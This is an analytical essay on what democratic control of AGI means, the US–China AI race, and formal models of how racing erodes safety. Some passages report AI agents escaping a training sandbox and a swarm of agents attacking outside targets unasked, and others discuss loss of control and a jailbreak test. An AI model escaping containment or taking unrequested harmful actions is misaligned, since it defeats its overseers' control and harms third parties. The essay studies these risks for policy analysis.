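# Democratic control of AGI: making AI safe, governing it, or getting it first

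## What "control of AGI" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The term goes back to 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. Until then, most AI researchers had built "expert systems", programs that followed explicit rules and worked only in one narrow field, and "AGI" described the opposite goal. Companies revived the term in the 2010s, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published by OpenAI, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". AI Now reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft instead defined it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

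Most definitions of AGI differ from each other less than those two do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the contributors each chose their own definition. The editors found that most of these definitions shared the same elements: tasks of some value, performance at or above the human level, a general scope and some autonomy.

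People still disagree about how near AGI is. AI Now cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The survey is old for this field. By the end of 2026 mathematicians were coming to terms with an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Landymore (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

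Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the US government has also officially used the word for AI in general, so an American official who uses it may mean ordinary AI.) Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work toward such systems by training models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, using an enormous number of examples, and it takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and computing time. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

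A liberal democracy is a state whose citizens choose and remove their government in free elections, whose laws protect individual rights, and whose courts and legislature can check the executive. Because power is deliberately divided in such a state, the claim that "liberal democracies should control AGI" is unclear about who would have control, as well as what "control" means. The controller could be a president, a parliament, a court, the voters, or a private company headquartered in the country.

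### Four meanings

The people who run an AI system have technical control of it if they can direct, correct and stop it. They do this through alignment training, monitoring, sealed-off test environments and ways of shutting the system down. Loss of control means that the system keeps doing something nobody wants and nobody can make it stop. OpenAI writes in *AI progress and recommendations* that developers should not deploy superintelligent systems they cannot "robustly align and control".

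Alignment and control are different. A badly aligned system may still be under control if its operators catch what it does and switch it off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, worry about the reverse case. In a November 2026 post, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. As far as its users could tell, it would do what they intended, but they would have no way to check.

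Possession is a simpler kind of control. It means having a capable system and deciding who may use it. A company or government pursues it by doing research, building data centres and power plants, and guarding the weights against theft. It fails if a rival builds something as good or better first, or copies the weights.

Public control is the authority of elected governments, courts and citizens over those who build and use AI. They exercise it through statutes, inspections, lawsuits and elections. It fails when a few executives make decisions that affect everyone and voters cannot overrule them, or when officials use their authority over AI for their own ends. Companies have endorsed public control in general terms. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and said people around the world should decide democratically on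 the limits of AI, but it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Denial means keeping rivals from the chips, models or knowledge they need. A government can rarely do this to another country directly, so it makes rules for its own exporters and investors and helps its companies keep secrets. Denial fails if the rival buys the chips through a third country, steals the weights or learns to make its own. Even when it succeeds, it changes only how far ahead or behind the rival is, and doesn't make the AI system at home safer or more accountable.

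Plenty of people want all of this together. Zhang (2023), in *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity*, is a good specimen. Writing for ASPI Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian security think tank, Zhang wanted:

- prizes for aligning AGI, starting with an Australian fund of at least $100 million (technical control);
- "as large a lead as possible" for the democracies (possession);
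- laws that let regulators pause or shut down exceptionally risky projects (public control);
- tighter limits on China's access to technology, data and investment (denial).

Zhang called the balance between innovation and safety "tricky" and thought that democracies should neither give up leadership nor continue with models that lack basic safety. The article does not discuss what a government should do if it cannot both lead and keep its models safe.

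### How they come apart

A developer can own an AI system without having technical control of it. OpenAI owned the model and ran the training when one of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI could still halt the work, so this was a lapse, well short of a general loss of control. But ownership had not prevented the escape, and there is no obvious reason it would give a government more control than a company, so a state might win a race to AGI and still be unable to direct it.

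Technical control doesn't bring public control either. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Landymore reports that he wanted to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Even if this was the right decision, Anthropic made it on its own initiative and can reverse it the same way. Marietje Schaake's book *The Tech Coup*, cited in a GeekWire piece on AI and democracy, makes the broader complaint that unelected companies now perform functions that once belonged to governments.

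A dictatorship could have excellent technical control of AGI, and the better alignment works, the more it matters whose intentions the system carries out. Zhang feared that a Chinese team might "develop and tame" AGI first, and that the Communist Party would use it for repression at home and interference abroad. Much of the argument for a democratic lead starts from that possibility.

Denial can coexist with very little public control at home. The AI Now Institute argues that under both Biden and Trump, the US government acted as "chief enabler" of American AI firms through investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction, while its export controls became more aggressive. The charge is too sweeping for the Biden years, since Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, as Zhang noted at the time. Still, the combination makes sense as policy, because a government that sees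 AI mainly as a contest with China has a motive both to restrict Chinese firms and to leave its own alone.

In another mismatch that gets less attention, a legislature could give a court full power to order an AI system shut down, but the engineers who received the order might be unable to carry it out. Controlling the builders gives the public control of the system only to the extent that the builders can control it.

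### Altman's article of 2024

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post in July 2024, Sam Altman asked which countries would control AI. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead and spread its benefits, or authoritarian states would use it to "cement and expand their power", and that "there is no third option". He had told Axios (2024) the day before that the democratic world needed "to win here".

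Altman asked for four things. He wanted American firms to secure their weights and training data against theft, and the country to build far more data centres and power plants. He wanted the US government to clarify its export controls and decide which chips, data and code may be kept in data centres abroad. He also wanted the world to find ways to agree on norms for safe development, perhaps through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency or ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system. He wrote that agreeing on norms would mean talking to China.

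The list is mostly about possessing AI and partly about denying it to others, though Altman wanted developers in friendly countries to have ready access to open-source models. Public control appears only at the international level, and only slightly. In the article, Altman gave American voters no particular authority over OpenAI and treated government mainly as a partner in security and construction. He used "democratic AI" to mean AI from a democratic country, and argued that it was ahead because the American political system "has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs and academics".

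OpenAI stood to gain from most of these requests, as readers noticed. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes a general undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory safety rules, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought the article fell short on the rest.

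### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, leaders of the same companies were using "control" to ask whether people of any country would keep making the decisions. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said that people in the industry did not all think this was good, but they shared "the intuition that it is inevitable". OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

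A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars: if the machine demonstrably saves more lives, insisting on a human driver means more people die. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had said that he wanted people to have "agency over the future", though neither named Anthropic.

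Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to humans. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei's main complaint was that Axios had failed to distinguish AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared AI governing society to autocracy, which he said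 would not be justified even if it were more efficient. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is fair, and most of the quoted remarks do concern tasks, but many cases fall in between. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Such a system would be completing a task while also doing much of what governments do. And a society could automate many tasks, each for a sound reason, without ever voting on the combined result. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a similar outcome, in which finance and politics have become too complicated for any person to understand.

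Handing decisions over to AI is different from losing control of it, because people who delegate a decision may keep the power to take it back. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Delegation first puts public control at risk, since voters cannot easily hold anyone responsible for a decision that no person made.

The executives in this dispute sell competing products. In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes Amodei accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Amodei said this a week after Anthropic went public, on a day when its shares dipped below their first-day price. Castro thinks the executives may differ less than their rhetoric suggests, and their public statements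 support her view.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman then proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and loosen the limits as safety methods improve. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Altman had also left most of these questions of public control open in 2024. His older concern remains too, since one of the post's three "lenses" for looking at AI development is national.

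### Racing and governing

Two policies, often set against each other, lie behind these usages. One is to race to build the strongest systems first and keep rivals behind. Donald Trump said in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," a remark that Greminger (2026) quotes with disapproval in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. The other is to govern development through laws, limits or agreements that set what companies may build and how fast. The most restrictive form of this is a halt. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) covers a call by scientists, policymakers and actors to stop work on superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable.

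Even the word "race" can mean different things. The RAND collection cites an article that identifies five separate races between the United States and China alone. Its contributors also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and open race might be safer than a long period in which each side guesses at what the other has, while Miles Brundage thinks that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners.

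Many of the people involved want some of both policies. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the same post where they ask for limits. Amodei wants what Landymore calls a "speed limit", while Anthropic is still preparing its next model. Self-interest could explain this, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also describes a practical difficulty. Companies risk falling behind if they slow down and losing control of what they build if they press ahead. Many AI executives and researchers say they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and they have asked governments and rivals for restraint across the whole field.

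## Why some argue that democracies must stay ahead

The case for getting AGI before China does usually runs like this:

1. AI will decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. An authoritarian state with the best AI would use it to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
3. China is such a state, and it is close behind the United States.
4. Whoever leads in AI will shape the rules for everyone else.
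5. A clear lead also leaves the leader time to be careful.

Proponents conclude that democracies should get ahead and stay there. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote an early version of this argument in June 2024. His book-length *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis.

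In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared superintelligence with the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He didn't expect nuclear weapons to save the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

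Aschenbrenner also thought that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could turn on them, whereas robots could be perfectly obedient. He wrote that he favored democracies because he didn't know what the right values were and wanted political systems that could correct their mistakes, not because "our values are better". Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons.

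In October 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Current Affairs, a magazine hostile to the idea, describes it as an alliance of democracies that gets powerful AI first and uses its head start to restrain the autocracies. The allies would keep advanced chips from their adversaries, aim for military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that the strategy was against America's own security interests and said that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". In Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an admirer of Amodei's essay also wrote of hegemony, listing "perhaps even securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies" among the things the essay envisions.

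After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic complained that the meeting had lacked urgency and listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the topics the next summit should prioritize.

By January 2026, Amodei was also worried about democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed four ways AI could help someone seize or keep power: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance of everyone's communications, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from what he called a "virtual Bismarck". He feared the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He wanted to arm democracies with AI but ban them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

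Amodei also answered some objections in that essay. He was not sure that nuclear deterrence would hold, partly because an attacker might use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country with no clear moment to retaliate. Other people hope that new defences will counter each new weapon, but he replied that such defences would need AI about as good as the attacker's. He feared that the leader could gain a permanent lead because each generation of AI can help build the next.

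The US government has accepted much of this argument. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that AI's "biggest risk" was China surpassing the United States, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, makes the case in the most detail. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

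- intelligence, or who has the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or who uses AI best in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, or who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy.

It considers intelligence the most important of these. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good.

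In the first scenario, the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with a major new ability that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The United States and its allies write the rules, and the United States has enough leverage to get China to negotiate over AI governance and trade.

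In the second scenario, the US government does too little and Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. China deploys AI faster than the United States does. Its military hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most of the world, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, second-tier Chinese models across poorer countries.

Anthropic wrote the scenarios to recommend a policy, and they leave out some outcomes that would weaken the case for it. Neither scenario shows China catching up despite tighter US controls, or the United States keeping its lead and misusing it. The company also has a commercial interest in the policy, since it competes with cheap Chinese models and the measures it recommends would hold back their makers. The Decoder reported in January that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million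 Pentagon contract. These interests are a reason to check the company's evidence independently, but they don't make its argument wrong.

### Power and repression

The Gulf War comparison holds only if AI can produce decades of progress in military technology within a year or two. Nobody has seen this happen, but it is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors.

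Faster research still has to be turned into equipment. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that a country whose models score higher on benchmarks still has to find the minerals, build the factories, generate the electricity and train the engineers to make drones, then get them to where the fighting is. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama administration, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that power comes from spreading AI through an economy. Anthropic partly agrees, accepting that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster. If that is possible, a lead in models can't be decisive by itself.

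Software is the exception because it needs no factory. Anthropic reports that after Firefox's developers gained access to its Mythos Preview model, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same ability to break into systems. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the example shows how even a short lead could matter.

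A ruler who wants to repress people needs others to do the spying and shooting, and they sometimes refuse. Anthropic writes that authoritarian rule has always been limited by "its dependence on human enforcers" and that powerful AI "may remove that dependency". As evidence of this trend, it cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities.

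Xinjiang is good evidence that the Chinese government will use AI for repression, but it doesn't show that repression can work without human enforcers. *Situational Awareness* describes the current Chinese system as combining phone tracking and facial recognition with "an army of citizens" who report on their neighbours. So the claim that human enforcers will no longer be needed is still only a plausible forecast.

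Another objection is to inferring coercion abroad from repression at home. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a country is run internally, and that anyone assessing the threat to other countries should ask whether the government is aggressive. That distinction is fair, but supporters of a democratic lead do offer evidence about China's conduct abroad. Anthropic cites Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies, and Aschenbrenner cites Beijing's threats against Taiwan. They need to make that case separately because repression in Xinjiang doesn't establish that China threatens other countries.

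A lead also helps people inside China less than the argument implies. If American models are two years ahead, the Chinese government will still have today's American capabilities in two years, and it doesn't need the world's best model to surveil its citizens. Amodei himself thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China". He hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, but that would take some kind of pressure as well as a lead.

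### What China is trying to do

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, disagrees with American officials, who often talk as if the United States and China were pursuing the same goal. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI". They want to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services, which is the purpose of Beijing's "AI Plus" programme. On the Brookings podcast, he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously without treating human-level AI as the goal.

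Journalists describe something similar. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds that Chinese officials are focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they "can monitor and steer". Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner.

Chinese companies are harder to fit into this picture. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post's tentative impression is that Chinese AI companies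 are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in human-level AI but not, or not yet, in artificial superintelligence.

At least one Chinese researcher feels caught in a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he loves. He keeps working on AI because he thinks other companies would build the models anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

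So Beijing seems mainly interested in deploying AI, while some Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI. That weakens the claim that the American and Chinese governments are racing to build AGI. The case for keeping a lead is less affected, because it requires only that China *could* build AGI, and a government that isn't seeking AGI could still use it once a company had built it. Beijing's aims may also change. Chan attributes them partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI".

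### How careful Chinese laboratories are

Anthropic says that Chinese developers already take less care over safety than American ones. It reports that as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals). DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. In April 2026, an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused CBRN-related requests far less often than American frontier models did.

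These differences are large, and Moonshot's result suggests that they were not limited to DeepSeek. But they concern misuse. A model that helps a criminal is doing what its user wants, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence about whether the developer could keep control of a much more capable system. The figure of 3 in 13 counts only what companies published, and some may have run unpublished tests.

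The figures are also getting old, and later signs suggest that Chinese officials take the larger dangers seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. In November, an article in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though the article didn't call for slowing down. Rapley thinks that in many respects Beijing takes AI's threats more seriously than Washington does.

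The American record gives little reason for complacency either. Amodei writes in the September essay, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". But in the same essay he describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and says that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies have been more open about their testing than Chinese ones and better at refusing dangerous requests, but it is much less clear that they are better at keeping control of their most capable systems.

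### Who sets the rules

The claim that whoever leads in AI shapes the rules for everyone deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Anthropic says the political systems that produce the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms" for its use, but gives little argument for this. The claim has some merit, because a company that builds an AI system decides what the system will refuse to do, and the company's own government can regulate it directly.

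But people are affected by the systems they use, which may not be the most advanced. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Rapley adds that Beijing offers its regulatory framework to trading partners that adopt Chinese AI. Edelman recalls being in the room when American security officials realised that they had lost out on 5G mobile networks and would have to rely on hardware made elsewhere. A country can therefore be ahead in capability and still lose influence over the rules. This happens in Anthropic's second scenario, where China gains much of its influence because its AI is cheap and "good enough".

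### Whether an American lead is a democratic one

When advocates write "democracies", they mostly mean the United States. In Anthropic's first scenario, every frontier laboratory is American. Whether an American lead is also a democratic lead depends on what happens to American institutions and how the US government treats its allies.

In *A Strategy For Democratic Survival*, OBrien (2025) argues that the United States is moving away from its traditional democratic allies and toward the world's leading dictatorships, and he wants the other democracies to work together to constrain it. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans worry about relying on American models that the US government could cut off. Someone in China may see an American lead as control by a few companies. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced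 AI and would rather everyone had cheap, open access to it.

In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain, using a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries, the Miami Herald reported. In March, Anthropic won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology. The episode supports both sides of the debate over whether democracies must stay ahead. Officials used a national security power against a domestic company, but a Chinese company could hardly count on a court to intervene.

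Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that even a flawed democracy is better than a one-party state, because voters in a democracy can remove the government. I find that partly persuasive, but it depends on elections and courts continuing to work.

Amodei accepts the condition. He notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and that a government could get around the rest because AI tools need so few people to operate them. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

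### How far ahead, and in what

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. His main complaint is that people who call for a lead rarely define one. Different countries can be ahead in benchmarks, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, manufacturing, energy or everyday use. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard thinks an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, which depends on whether it works outside a benchmark, can beat the other side's countermeasures and will last beyond the next model release.

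Sebastian Mallaby says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that people "get quite confused" about what AI competition means. He prefers to ask who holds the choke points, the parts of the supply chain that others depend on.

Anthropic at least puts a number on the lead, 12 to 24 months in model capability. This is a clearer answer to how far ahead democracies must stay than most advocates give. But a gap in months measures only how long one side takes to match the other's models, not how much harm could be done or prevented in the meantime.

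The post introducing Anthropic's paper says that Chinese companies catch up with and even overtake America in the second scenario, but in the scenario itself they are still a few months behind. So the paper compares a long American lead with a short one. Most of the dangers it describes come from China having very good AI soon, whoever is ahead.

The value of the extra months depends largely on how fast AI improves itself. If each generation speeds up the next, a year could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, and Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent winner makes sense. If progress is steadier, China gets the same capabilities a year later, and the value of the lead depends on how democracies use that year. Bauschard warns that a very large lead could also be dangerous, because Beijing might decide to act before it was too late.

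Advocates also want to use the lead for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-year lead would leave room to stop for perhaps six months and work on alignment, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all". But each month a country spends on caution brings its rival a month closer, so it can't count the same months as both a safety margin and a military advantage. Aschenbrenner only partly acknowledges this tension when he speaks of "cashing in" parts of the lead.

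## How racing affects the care developers take

A developer with a lead can give up some of it to work on safety, but how much it gives up depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the precipice*. Later researchers have kept the basic idea but changed many of the assumptions.

### The model step by step

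Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, a number for its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

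A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader picks a safety level *s*. Its rival can then do one of two things:

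- Let the leader win. This is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival, which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of seeing someone else succeed.
- Overtake. The rival has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety level to just under *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *e* × *s* > *D*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses the highest *s* for which *e* × *s* is no more than *D*. This is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for any number of teams, with *D* as the gap between the top two.

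With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The leader would like to be more careful, but if it chose 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The rival would prefer that 30 percent chance of success to a win by the leader, which it considers worthless. If *e* falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If *D* also rises to 0.5, then *D*/*e* is 1 and the leader takes every precaution.

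People who want a democratic lead and people who want restraint can both use this formula. A larger lead, *D*, lets the leader take more care, and once *D* reaches 1, the leader can be completely safe at any level of enmity the paper considers. The case for restraint rests on *e*, because with greater enmity the leader needs a larger lead to take the same care. If a government doubles its lead with export controls, and the controls also double the enmity, the leader takes as much care as before.

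*D* measures how much safety the rival would have to give up to catch up, not how many months behind it is. A six-month lead could be a large *D* if good precautions take only a few weeks, while Aschenbrenner's two-year lead might be a small one if alignment takes years of work.

The leader also has to worry about its closest rival, which may not be Chinese. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by 0.8, with an enmity of 1, and leads another American company by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.5. The Chinese rival alone would let it choose a safety level of 0.8, but the American rival forces it down to 0.2. This is a rough extension of the paper's model, which gives every pair of teams the same enmity. A long national lead therefore does little for safety if several companies in the leading country are nearly tied.

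### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the only equilibrium (a set of choices where no team gains by changing its own choice alone) is for every team to take no precautions.

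Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. If the teams know each other's capabilities, and µ and *e* are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. But if each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger at high values of µ, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

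The paper's least intuitive result concerns information. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, *e* = 1 | µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, since they can't tell whether cutting corners would win. If teams do know their own capability, whether it's safer for them to know their rivals' as well depends on the enmity between them. When all capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. When each team knows only its own, a weak team may take risks, but it wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare if µ is high.

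Armstrong and colleagues suggest several remedies, including merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries. They also suggest that keeping capabilities secret could help in some conditions, though they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### What later models change

The 2013 model is a single race with one winner. The teams cannot respond to their rivals' earlier choices, no government sets rules, and safety work never improves a product. All the teams also agree on how bad a disaster would be. Each of these assumptions affects the result.

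Luck also affects who wins, so the more capable laboratory doesn't always make the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. When a small advantage always wins, their model gives the same *D*/*e* as before. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and states usually take more care. Public information also becomes safer than private information, which reverses part of the 2013 result.

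The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger when a country's real capabilities are hidden from its rival. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had built four. A government that overestimates its rival can start a dangerous race by itself, so it matters whether Beijing is really pursuing AGI.

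Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the two sides disagree about how bad a disaster would be. They assume that democracies mind disasters more, by analogy with the greater care they take to limit casualties in war. A democracy then takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. If that assumption is right, democratic values don't protect a developer from the pressure of the race. The pressure also grows if the loser can cause a disaster too, because each side's own precautions then protect it less. That seems closer to the real situation, in which companies in second and third place also test and release powerful systems.

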